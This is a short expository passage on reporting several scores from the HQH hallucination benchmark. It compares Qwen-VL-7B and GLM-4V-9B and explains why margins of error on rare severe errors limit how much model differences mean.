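Reporting several scores avoids choosing weights in advance. With HQH's three columns, a reader who wants short answers can prefer Qwen-VL-7B to GLM-4V-9B, while one who only needs the main answer can choose GLM-4V-9B. But developers can emphasise whichever score improved, and each score for a rare kind of error is based on few cases. If 2% of 1,000 answers contain a severe error, that is 20 answers, with a 95% margin of error of about nine either way. Two models would need to differ by more than half that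 rate for the difference to mean much.
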